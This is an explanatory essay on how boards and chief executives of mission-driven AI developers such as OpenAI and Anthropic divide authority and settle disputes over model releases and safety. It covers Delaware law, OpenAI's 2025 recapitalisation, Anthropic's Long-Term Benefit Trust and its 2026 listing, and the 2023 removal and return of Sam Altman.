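# How boards and chief executives of mission-driven AI organisations settle disputes over safety

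## What boards and chief executives disagree about

A mission-driven AI organisation is an AI developer whose founding documents set a public purpose, such as safe development, alongside or above profit. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each has a board of directors, which holds the legal power to run the organisation, and a chief executive, who runs it from day to day. Both have to serve the purpose, but they sometimes disagree about what it requires, for example whether a new model is ready for release, how much money safety research should get, or whether to stop training a system that nobody yet knows how to control.

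The organisations' stated purposes leave plenty of room for disagreement. Anthropic has to weigh its shareholders' interests against the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A director and a chief executive can both accept that phrase and still disagree about a particular release. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it used the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in its prospectus, by the count in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and warned investors that it might not achieve that purpose.

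### Who appoints, supervises and removes whom

Much of the relevant law is Delaware's, the US state where many large American companies register. Anthropic is one of them, according to the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages a corporation's affairs or directs those who do. Directors act as a group, normally by majority vote at a meeting, so a single director has no power to give the chief executive orders. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Powers and duties of corporation directors and officers*, the board usually makes the major business and policy decisions, while the officers, headed by the chief executive, carry them out and make the daily ones.

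The board hires and fires executives. The chief executive may resign at any time by written notice, and the board then fills the vacancy unless the bylaws provide otherwise. Either side can end the relationship alone, though an employment contract may make doing so expensive. A chief executive who thinks her dismissal was foolish will get little help from the courts, so the two sides usually have to settle such disputes themselves. Under the "business judgment rule", which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls the centrepiece of its corporate law, judges do not second-guess directors who acted with due care, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if the decision turns out badly.

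Supervising a chief executive is harder than appointing one. Pelletier's *IRS Guidelines for Good Governance for 501(c)(3) Organizations* explains that a charity's board can delegate daily management but remains responsible for overseeing it. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and staff, but directors are still expected to read those reports critically. This reliance is awkward because the chief executive supplies much of the information the board uses to judge the chief executive.

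In a company with shareholders, the board answers to them too. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove directors, with or without a reason. A charter can change this. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how Anthropic's charter lets an independent trust elect most of the board. Many nonprofits have no shareholders or outside members, and their directors choose their own successors.

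### A duty to a mission and a duty to shareholders

In a conventional company, the directors owe loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. They have wide discretion over how to pursue profit, but the aim is the best lawful outcome for the stockholders. That discretion narrows sharply when somebody offers to buy the company. Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, from Boston 25 News. He says that even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties.

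A nonprofit has no owners. It may earn money, but it cannot distribute profits to the people who control it. Like company directors, its directors owe duties of care and loyalty. Lorman (2018), a publisher of professional training, lists a further duty of obedience, which means acting within the organisation's purposes and seeing that it pursues its mission. A nonprofit board's duties can therefore require it to turn down revenue for the sake of safety. These duties are hard to enforce because the people a charity exists to benefit generally cannot sue, which leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. According to *The Guide to Not-For-Profit Governance* (2013), which the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges wrote for New York organisations, shareholders can hold a company's directors to account, but no private mechanism does the same for a nonprofit that neglects its mission.

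A public benefit corporation sits between the two. It is a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit in its charter. The company must report to stockholders on its progress towards that benefit at least every two years. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this form.

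The statute's requirement to "balance" gives directors wide discretion. A director meets it with a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Members of the public have no claim against a director who gets the balance wrong. Only shareholders can sue, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reports for Anthropic, 2% would be worth $30 billion, so going public would lower the threshold from $30 billion to $2 million. It would not let anyone other than shareholders sue, however, and they may have little incentive to enforce a mission that costs them money.

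On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery gave its first ruling on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) summarises the ruling. A private company short of capital had accepted financing that would raise two investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation cannot make that their only goal, and it dismissed the claims.

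The ruling should reassure a board that refuses a lucrative deal on safety grounds. It should probably also reassure a board that accepts one, since the same deference protects an informed and disinterested choice either way. The plaintiffs in this case complained about money, so it is still unknown how a court would treat directors whom shareholders accused of abandoning the public benefit. In practice, the corporate form seems to allow directors to put safety first without doing much to compel them.

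### What a safety reform is

Because the legal duty settles so little, people who want more caution usually ask for a specific safety reform, meaning a change that binds the organisation to be more cautious. A promise to take safety seriously does not count, because nobody could tell when the organisation had broken it.

A veto over releases gives a named person or committee the power to stop a model from reaching customers. Its strength depends largely on how it is worded, including whether silence counts as approval and whether anyone can override the veto. A committee's title doesn't reliably show what powers it has. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, for example, and a committee with that name might be able to block a launch or only advise on one.

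A protected research budget reserves money, staff or computing power for safety work and prevents managers from moving them to products when a deadline approaches. It addresses a complaint Jan Leike made when he left a senior post at OpenAI in 2024. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*.

In outside testing, people who do not work for the organisation examine its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company intended to use independent evaluators with access like an employee's, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. Who receives the findings is important to a board, because directors remain as dependent on the chief executive as before if the testers report only to management.

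A rule for pausing training specifies in advance which findings will halt work on a model and what conditions must be met to restart it. It is likely to be the most expensive of the four, since costly chips would sit idle while competitors carry on. Anthropic's position suggests how much this expense matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators whatever others do, but will not slow down unless the whole industry does too.

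### Conflict in two directions

People usually picture a cautious board and an ambitious chief executive. The chief executive meets customers, hears from investors and watches rivals launch products. Directors, who are mostly part-time and often have no stake in the next product, can take a longer view. OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is the case most people have in mind, although how large a part safety played in it is still disputed.

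Both sides have a serious case. Directors can point out that the organisation created their office so that someone without a commercial interest could say no. A chief executive can reply that she knows the technology far better than the directors do, and that an organisation that falls behind may lose the money, staff and influence it needs to make anyone else's AI safer. That is sometimes true, but any chief executive who wants to release something can say the same, so a board has reason to ask for evidence each time.

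A chief executive can also want more caution than the board or the investors will accept. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow the improvement of their models. Altman had just told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes the pressures against slowing down: both companies were planning share sales, both feared that an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law, and Chinese developers had competitive models. Investors who buy into such a company are paying for growth. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School says they are funding a race to more autonomous AI while the company concedes that capability could outpace safety, which he calls a governance issue.

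A board gives up little by supporting an appeal to the whole industry, but disagreement is harder to settle when a chief executive wants to hold back a model alone and the directors believe a less careful competitor will take the customers. Their objection may not be about money. If the competitor's model is more dangerous, holding back could leave the world worse off, and a director with a duty to the mission would be right to raise this. The chief executive may answer that every developer can make the same argument, and that one of them has to stop first.

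Staff are also involved in these disputes, and their loyalty matters a good deal to who wins. They do not always side with the chief executive. In November 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were accusing management of putting the AI race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

### Formal and real authority

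Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give the standard account of the difference between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions. One of their examples is a board and its management. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate but does so only when she knows enough to choose better. When she knows too little, she approves what the subordinate proposes, because picking blindly would probably be worse.

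Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board has time to understand 20 of every 100 release plans and the chief executive understands 90. The board imposes its own choice in 20 cases. In the other 80 it relies on the chief executive, who has a proposal ready nine times out of ten, so her choice prevails in 72 cases and nothing happens in the remaining 8. If she and the board favour the same plan only half the time, the directors have, without ever losing a vote, approved 36 plans that they would have rejected had they understood them.

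Anything that keeps the board ignorant shifts control further towards the chief executive. Aghion and Tirole show that superiors with too much to oversee lose control, and that urgent decisions get only a cursory look. The law professor John Coffee, quoted in Silk's *Good Governance Practices for 501(c)(3) Organizations* (2007), similarly said of American boards that a part-time board "is blind" unless managers or independent gatekeepers warn it of trouble. Assertive boards may also be told less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from her superior's does better by withholding information, since a well-informed superior will overrule her more often.

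The directors in the example sign because the wrong plan would only disappoint them. Aghion and Tirole note that even an uninformed superior can do more if one of the possible plans would cause real harm and she can verify what she hears. She can then withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful plan. This may be the paper's most useful point for AI boards, and it is a good argument for outside testing, which lets directors check a chief executive's assurances.

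The model is mainly about information. Real authority in an AI organisation also depends on whom the staff would follow, who can raise money, and how easily the board could replace the chief executive. Aghion and Tirole mention only in passing the wish to keep key people, and their basic model leaves out quitting because no decision in it makes the subordinate worse off than having no project. A dispute over safety can easily involve a superior's preferred choice that could hurt the subordinate badly, and they add that the right to quit becomes important in such cases.

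### Threats, and the usual course of a dispute

An outside option is what a party gets if it walks away from the negotiation. The better that option is, the less the party needs to concede. A chief executive might have another job waiting, or backers for a new company. The board's outside option is the organisation under a new chief executive, minus any staff and funding that would leave with the current one.

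A threat is credible when the other side believes the speaker would carry it out if refused. Credible threats are hard to make because carrying out a threat normally hurts the person who made it. If a founder who has spent ten years on a company says she will leave over a minor budget line, she may be sincere and still persuade nobody.

A resignation threat is a statement that the speaker will leave unless the other side meets a stated demand. Expressing general unhappiness does not count, because the listener cannot tell what would resolve it. Resigning in protest does not count either, as when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit publicly in September 2026 over the dangers of the technology. A protest resignation may change opinion, but someone who has already left cannot offer to stay in return for a concession. The board's counterpart to a resignation threat is dismissal.

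These disputes usually follow a recognisable order. The parties first establish who can decide the matter, because a demand is wasted on people who lack the power to grant it. One side then presses its demand, ideally for a specific reform, and argues for it on the merits. Many disagreements end there. If the dispute continues, someone raises the possibility of removal or departure, openly or by hint, and each side has to judge whether the other means it. Once the parties reach an agreement, they need to write it down, including who must act and by what date, while both still remember the terms the same way.

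## Establishing who has the power to decide

A director who wants a model held back, or a chief executive who wants her board to adopt a testing rule, first has to find out who has the power to decide. The answer is usually in the founding documents, provided the reader asks the same questions about each organisation.

### Six questions for any structure

1. Who can remove the chief executive? Usually the board can, so the next step is to ask who can remove the directors, and who can remove those people in turn, until the chain reaches somebody whom nobody can remove. The answer is in the certificate of incorporation, which is the founding document a company files with the state, and in the bylaws, its internal rules.
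2. Who can stop a release? If a release needs a committee's approval, the committee can stop it by doing nothing. If the committee may only object, it has to notice the problem and act in time.
3. Who is entitled to information? A director of a Delaware corporation may inspect its books for any purpose reasonably related to her position. Trustees, advisers and observers get only what their agreements give them.
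4. Who controls money and computing power? The charter seldom settles this. Financing agreements and cloud contracts do, and a supplier without a vote can have more influence than a director.
5. Who can amend the rules, and by what majority? If the people whom a veto restrains can also repeal it, the veto lasts only as long as they tolerate it.
6. Who can enforce the rules in court? Usually it is the attorney general for a nonprofit and large shareholders for a public benefit corporation.

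It helps to write the source and its date beside each answer. These structures change often, so a description that was accurate two years ago may assign a power to a body that no longer holds it.

### OpenAI before November 2023

OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose directors controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The directors owed the subsidiary's investors no duty to increase profits, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Altman had helped design the arrangement so that OpenAI could build powerful AI without the usual commercial incentives.

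On the first three questions, this board was about as strong as a board can be. It could dismiss the chief executive and direct the subsidiary, and it filled its own vacancies, so shareholders could not vote directors out. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was registered, and California, where it operated, were the officials best placed to sue the directors if they neglected the charitable purpose.

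Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and the staff held valuable equity. Neither had a vote, but when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, pressure from both helped to bring him back within five days.

### Who may hold back an OpenAI model

The board's power over releases became explicit only after that dispute. In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy under which it tests models for catastrophic risks. Management would decide whether a model was safe enough to release, and its decision would stand unless the board reversed it.

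In May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board, led by four directors including Altman. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Fortune (2024) observed that Altman's role might attract scrutiny, since Leike had just left with complaints about the company's safety culture. A chief executive on such a committee helps to review his own releases. According to OpenAI, Altman was still a member when Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee. In September 2024 OpenAI reconstituted the committee without Altman, made Kolter its chair and let it delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

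The 2023 rule has survived these changes, although power has shifted towards the committee. An April 2025 revision of the framework kept the board's right to reverse management's decisions and gave the committee the job of reviewing them. Six months later, OpenAI accepted conditions from the attorneys general that gave the committee the power to halt a release, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would permit.

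Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes the committee as having final authority over the release of new models. That is fair if it means that management cannot override a halt. But the conditions describe a power to intervene, so a model can still be released without the committee's approval if the committee takes no view on it. Anyone negotiating over this power might therefore ask for a fixed period between the committee's receipt of the test results and the launch.

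### OpenAI after the October 2025 recapitalisation

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, a reorganisation of its ownership. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the Foundation kept control through its power to appoint every director of the company. The Foundation also holds a large stake in the company. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, and its remit covers all of OpenAI.

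The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan for a year, and their conditions matter more to a safety dispute than the change of corporate form. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general published in October 2025, the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's, but may observe the company board's meetings. Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, had to have no seat on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general of significant changes to its governance.

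A further condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, rather than balancing it against other interests as they usually would. If a director wants to delay a launch on safety grounds, her colleagues may not vote against her because of the lost revenue. They can still disagree about whether the model is dangerous or argue that delay would itself harm the mission.

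Enforcement is also somewhat better than under the old structure, because the attorneys general can now hold OpenAI to specific commitments, whereas before they had a broadly worded charitable purpose. Private litigants have had less success. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, lost before a federal jury in May 2026, as Gioino notes.

### What Paul Christiano's appointment added

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and became an adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Jordan News, he has warned that rapid development could lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry,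 including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that the official was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The Foundation's own announcement describes him as only a non-voting observer at the company.

An observer can usually attend meetings, hear what management tells the directors, and ask questions if the chair allows it. Observers cannot vote and do not count towards the quorum, the minimum attendance a board needs to act. They also lack a director's legal right to inspect the books, so their access depends on the terms they have agreed. When a board takes legal advice, it commonly asks observers to leave. If OpenAI Group's directors voted to release a model Christiano thought unsafe, he could not vote against the release on that board.

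He could, however, take what he had heard to the committee, which can halt the release and where he does have a vote. He also votes on the Foundation's board, which can replace the company's directors. His seat at the company is therefore useful mainly for the information it gives him to use in those two roles. Both bodies decide collectively, so he would lose if he were the only dissenter. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have two directors without a seat on the company's board by October 2026, and the appointment appears to meet that requirement.

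The OpenAI Foundation says that, as a government adviser, he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the government's independence, but it also takes a specialist away from the public body best equipped to check the company's claims.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, but it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the number of directors it elects was to increase gradually. In late 2023 the Trust chose one of the five directors, and it was eventually to choose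 three.

The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. A spokesperson said so in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* interprets the 2026 prospectus the same way. But the directors the Trust elects can vote to dismiss him. After OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried clients and investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the Trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. She seems to be right, since a board majority can dismiss a chief executive at almost any company. Israel's claim is more plausible if it means that a sudden dismissal is unlikely, because Anthropic's directors do owe duties to shareholders and would find one harder to justify.

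The right to elect directors gives little power while the seats are empty. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, tracked the membership of Anthropic's board through the first half of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority. In May, one director left, and by Kingston's count the remaining six were three elected by the Trust and three elected by the stockholders.

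The prospectus for the share sale set out a board of seven. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister.

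The Trust formally elects four of the seven directors, as many accounts say, but it and the founders' side must agree on who fills the seventh seat. If all seven directors attend a meeting, it normally takes four votes to dismiss Dario Amodei. If he is on the board and leaves the room, it still takes four of the remaining six. The Trust could replace its own three directors with people determined to remove him and still need the seventh director's vote. The founders' side also needs that vote to push through a release that the Trust's three directors oppose.

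Gioino adds that some board decisions at Anthropic require a supermajority, so anyone counting votes also needs to check whether the disputed decision is one of them.

### What the November 2026 listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Priced at $83, they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale and a private placement with large technology companies together raised more than $107 billion.

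The new shareholders got very little say. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single Class F share through a company, Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, which is enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The Los Angeles Times concluded that investors would have to trust the founders.

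Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder, including Dario Amodei, has one vote on how to use that share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct it. Even with his sister's support, Dario Amodei would need two more founders' votes, and four of his colleagues could outvote him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose recent share sale concentrated power in Musk.

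The right to override the Trust also seems to have changed hands. Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust and remove its directors, according to Gioino. thezvi finds that, under the structure described in the prospectus, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which carry no right to profits. The company allots these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock that staff have pledged to charity. Anyone relying on the Trust in a dispute should find out the exact majority that an override needs, and whether one founder's departure would change it.

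This leaves the override with people who work at the company. That may be better for the mission, since staff who joined Anthropic because of its attitude to safety are less likely than outside funds to abolish the Trust for the sake of quarterly results. But if the Trust were in dispute with the chief executive, his co-founders and employees would be judging the dispute. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that staff can side overwhelmingly with a chief executive.

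The founders' voting share and the employees' shares will eventually expire together. thezvi expects the Trust to run the company from then on. The Standard reports that the board will then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow an outsider's attempt to take control through elections. The prospectus also covers the possibility of someone hostile to the mission acquiring the Class T stock. The directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions, although a hostile holder could presumably choose directors who read them loosely.

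The financial pressure on Anthropic's board now comes from the company's spending commitments rather than its investors. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was nearly twice the $69.8 billion it had to pay within a year under its purchase commitments and leases, so no investor could soon force a decision by withholding funds. But its total commitments were about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and many of these contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. A pause in training would therefore save little money and might reduce the revenue needed to meet those commitments.

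Google and Amazon have influence over Anthropic that the share register does not show. Each holds a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and thezvi lists both among the holders of Class N shares, which carry no ordinary vote. Neither can elect a director, but the chief executive has to keep both willing to do business because they are also two of Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing power.

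The listing also lowered the threshold for shareholder suits. At the first day's closing price, about 20,600 shares would meet it. The Trust probably could not bring such a suit, because it holds one share with no economic rights. If it thinks the directors have neglected the mission, it would have to replace them rather than sue.

### The three structures compared

| Question | OpenAI before November 2023 | OpenAI after October 2025 | Anthropic after November 2026 |
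|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the chief executive? | The nonprofit's board, which chose its own members | The company's board, whose directors the Foundation appoints and can replace | The company's board; the Trust elects three of seven directors alone and a fourth with the nominating committee's consent |
| Who can stop a release? | The nonprofit's board, under its general powers | The Safety and Security Committee, or the company's board | The company's board; the Trust only through its choice of directors |
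| Who is entitled to information? | The directors | Directors of each board; the committee in its oversight role; observers on agreed terms | The directors; trustees on agreed terms; shareholders through public filings |
| Who controls money and computing power? | Management, with heavy dependence on Microsoft | Management, with dependence on investors and suppliers; the Foundation owns a large stake | Management, with large cash reserves and long-term contracts with suppliers |
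| Who can amend the rules? | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation and the company, under the attorneys general's conditions | The founders control ordinary shareholder votes and, with employees, can overrule the Trust on thezvi's reading |
| Who can enforce the rules in court? | Chiefly the attorneys general | The attorneys general; shareholders in the company with at least 2% | Shareholders with at least $2 million in stock |

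### Whether such structures restrain anyone

The best argument for these structures is that they give someone the authority to refuse. In an ordinary company, investors who dislike a costly delay can replace the directors who voted for it. OpenAI's investors cannot elect the company's directors, and Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the Trust. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has also warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense. People who bought shares after reading that warning will find it harder to object if Anthropic does so.

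The protection also covers a cautious chief executive. If Dario Amodei held back a profitable model, outside shareholders could not vote him out while at least four founders supported him. The board could still dismiss him if a majority thought the delay was a mistake. A cautious chief executive at OpenAI depends more on the directors, because OpenAI has no founders' share.

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, argues against giving such guardians too much independence. Gioino summarises Fried and Idan Reiter's study of what they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors with the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts followed, and seven American states withdrew nearly $1 billion of pension money.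 In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where Altman stayed and the directors who distrusted him left.

This warning is serious, but it rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians who could override investors in this way. The failures are also much easier to see than the successes. Gioino says that tensions at Ben & Jerry's stayed private for two decades before 2021, and management may have given way on some matters during that time because the directors could have forced it to. Both failures may have had less to do with the guardians' legal powers than with their lack of control over the business at Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever owned, and over the staff at OpenAI, who could go elsewhere.

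Fried prefers Anthropic's model because, when he wrote, investors could end the Trust. He calls this power a kill switch and expects it to make the trustees moderate, since they would not want to lose their positions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay first published on the website AI Lab Watch, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts, arguing that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried is probably right that a kill switch prevents reckless decisions. But the Trust matters most when caution is expensive, which is also when shareholders would most want to use the kill switch.

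Moving that power towards founders and staff answers part of the objection. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, so they have less to gain personally from a high share price. They still have an incentive to raise it, however, because a higher price means more money for the causes they support. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University raises a different worry in HeadTopics. She says Silicon Valley has echo chambers whose leaders sincerely believe that their work benefits humanity, and who may never ask how to measure that benefit.

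The main structural complaint about OpenAI is that its boards overlap. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, and Bret Taylor chairs both. The Foundation can replace the company's directors, but that power is of little use if they approve a risky release, because most of the people who would have to vote for replacement have just approved the release. Fried adds that Altman selected the current board. He does not expect these directors to do anything drastic soon, but he thinks a structure has to work with their successors too.

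The overlap makes the Foundation's power of appointment a weak check in any dispute where the company's directors agree with management. It has a reasonable defence, though, because a Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders would know less about the company, and in Aghion and Tirole's model uninformed overseers mostly approve what management proposes. Directors who serve on both boards at least see the budgets and launch plans. The Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check than the power of appointment, since it can act on a single release without a majority of the Foundation's board having to remove themselves from office. How much stronger depends on whether members without a seat on the company's board can persuade the rest of the committee.

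Expertise is a problem for the Trust as well. Kingston listed three trustees in mid-2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, an economist. He thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but had less to offer on losing control of an AI system. Christiano had been a trustee in 2023, before OpenAI's Foundation recruited him. thezvi describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its defenders can reply that trustees choose directors and do not have to evaluate models, but this helps only if those directors can evaluate them. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both would presumably need specialist advice to challenge management on a technical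 point.

Each of these arrangements also depends on wording that people can change. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's first incorporation document, from 2021, committed it to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions up to 2024 refer to humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the recapitalisation. Fried thinks this matters little, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety. He is more concerned about what happens if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price. He told Gioino he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. A director who depends on one of the agreement's conditions would want to know about such a request before the attorneys general answered it.

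## When a board dismisses the chief executive

OpenAI's nonprofit board had almost complete formal authority over the company when it dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back. This is the best-documented removal of a chief executive at a mission-driven AI organisation, because Elon Musk later sued OpenAI and his lawyers questioned most of the people involved under oath.

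### The vote

Six people sat on the board at the start of that month. Three were executives: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had not replaced three other directors who had left earlier in the year. A majority required four votes, so the three independents could not dismiss Altman without Sutskever.

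Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), which covered his testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's courtroom report for The Verge. The independent directors asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had sent the document by disappearing email because he feared leaks, and had not shown it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

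The board voted on 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The next day Sutskever told Altman over a video call that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Grand Prix. Those details come from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志.

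OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the board's work, and that the directors had lost confidence in him. Murati would be interim chief executive, and Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job. The board gave no example of what Altman had concealed or misstated. It also did not mention Sutskever's document or Murati's part in it, so the staff did not know that two of the company's most senior people had supplied the case against him.

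### The reversal

Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including the director of research. According to The New Yorker, as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he later called a "government-in-exile". On a tense call, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call remember him answering that he couldn't change his personality, though Altman says he does not recall it.

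By Sunday Murati was trying to rehire Altman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter saying they might follow the two men to Microsoft. Shear reportedly threatened to leave too.

The directors gave way on Tuesday, 21 November, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but not their board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Taylor and Summers were to oversee an outside review of what had happened (OpenAI, 2023).

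The old board never lost a vote. Even after Sutskever signed the staff letter, the other three directors were a majority of the four-member board and could have held out. They had the formal authority to run OpenAI without Altman, but by Monday it was doubtful that much of the company would remain.

### What made the staff's threat believable

More than 750 employees signed the letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Press reports at the time put the workforce at about 770. According to Hao, Murati signed first.

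People who threaten to quit usually face a job search, a loss of income and separation from their colleagues. Microsoft removed most of these risks for OpenAI's employees by saying it had room for all of them, and its chief technology officer offered to match their pay. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its technology, so a team that moved there could have carried on with much the same work.

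The pending share sale gave OpenAI's employees a reason to want Altman back. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and few people expected that price to hold if Altman and half the researchers left. Employees could not have saved the sale by moving to Microsoft.

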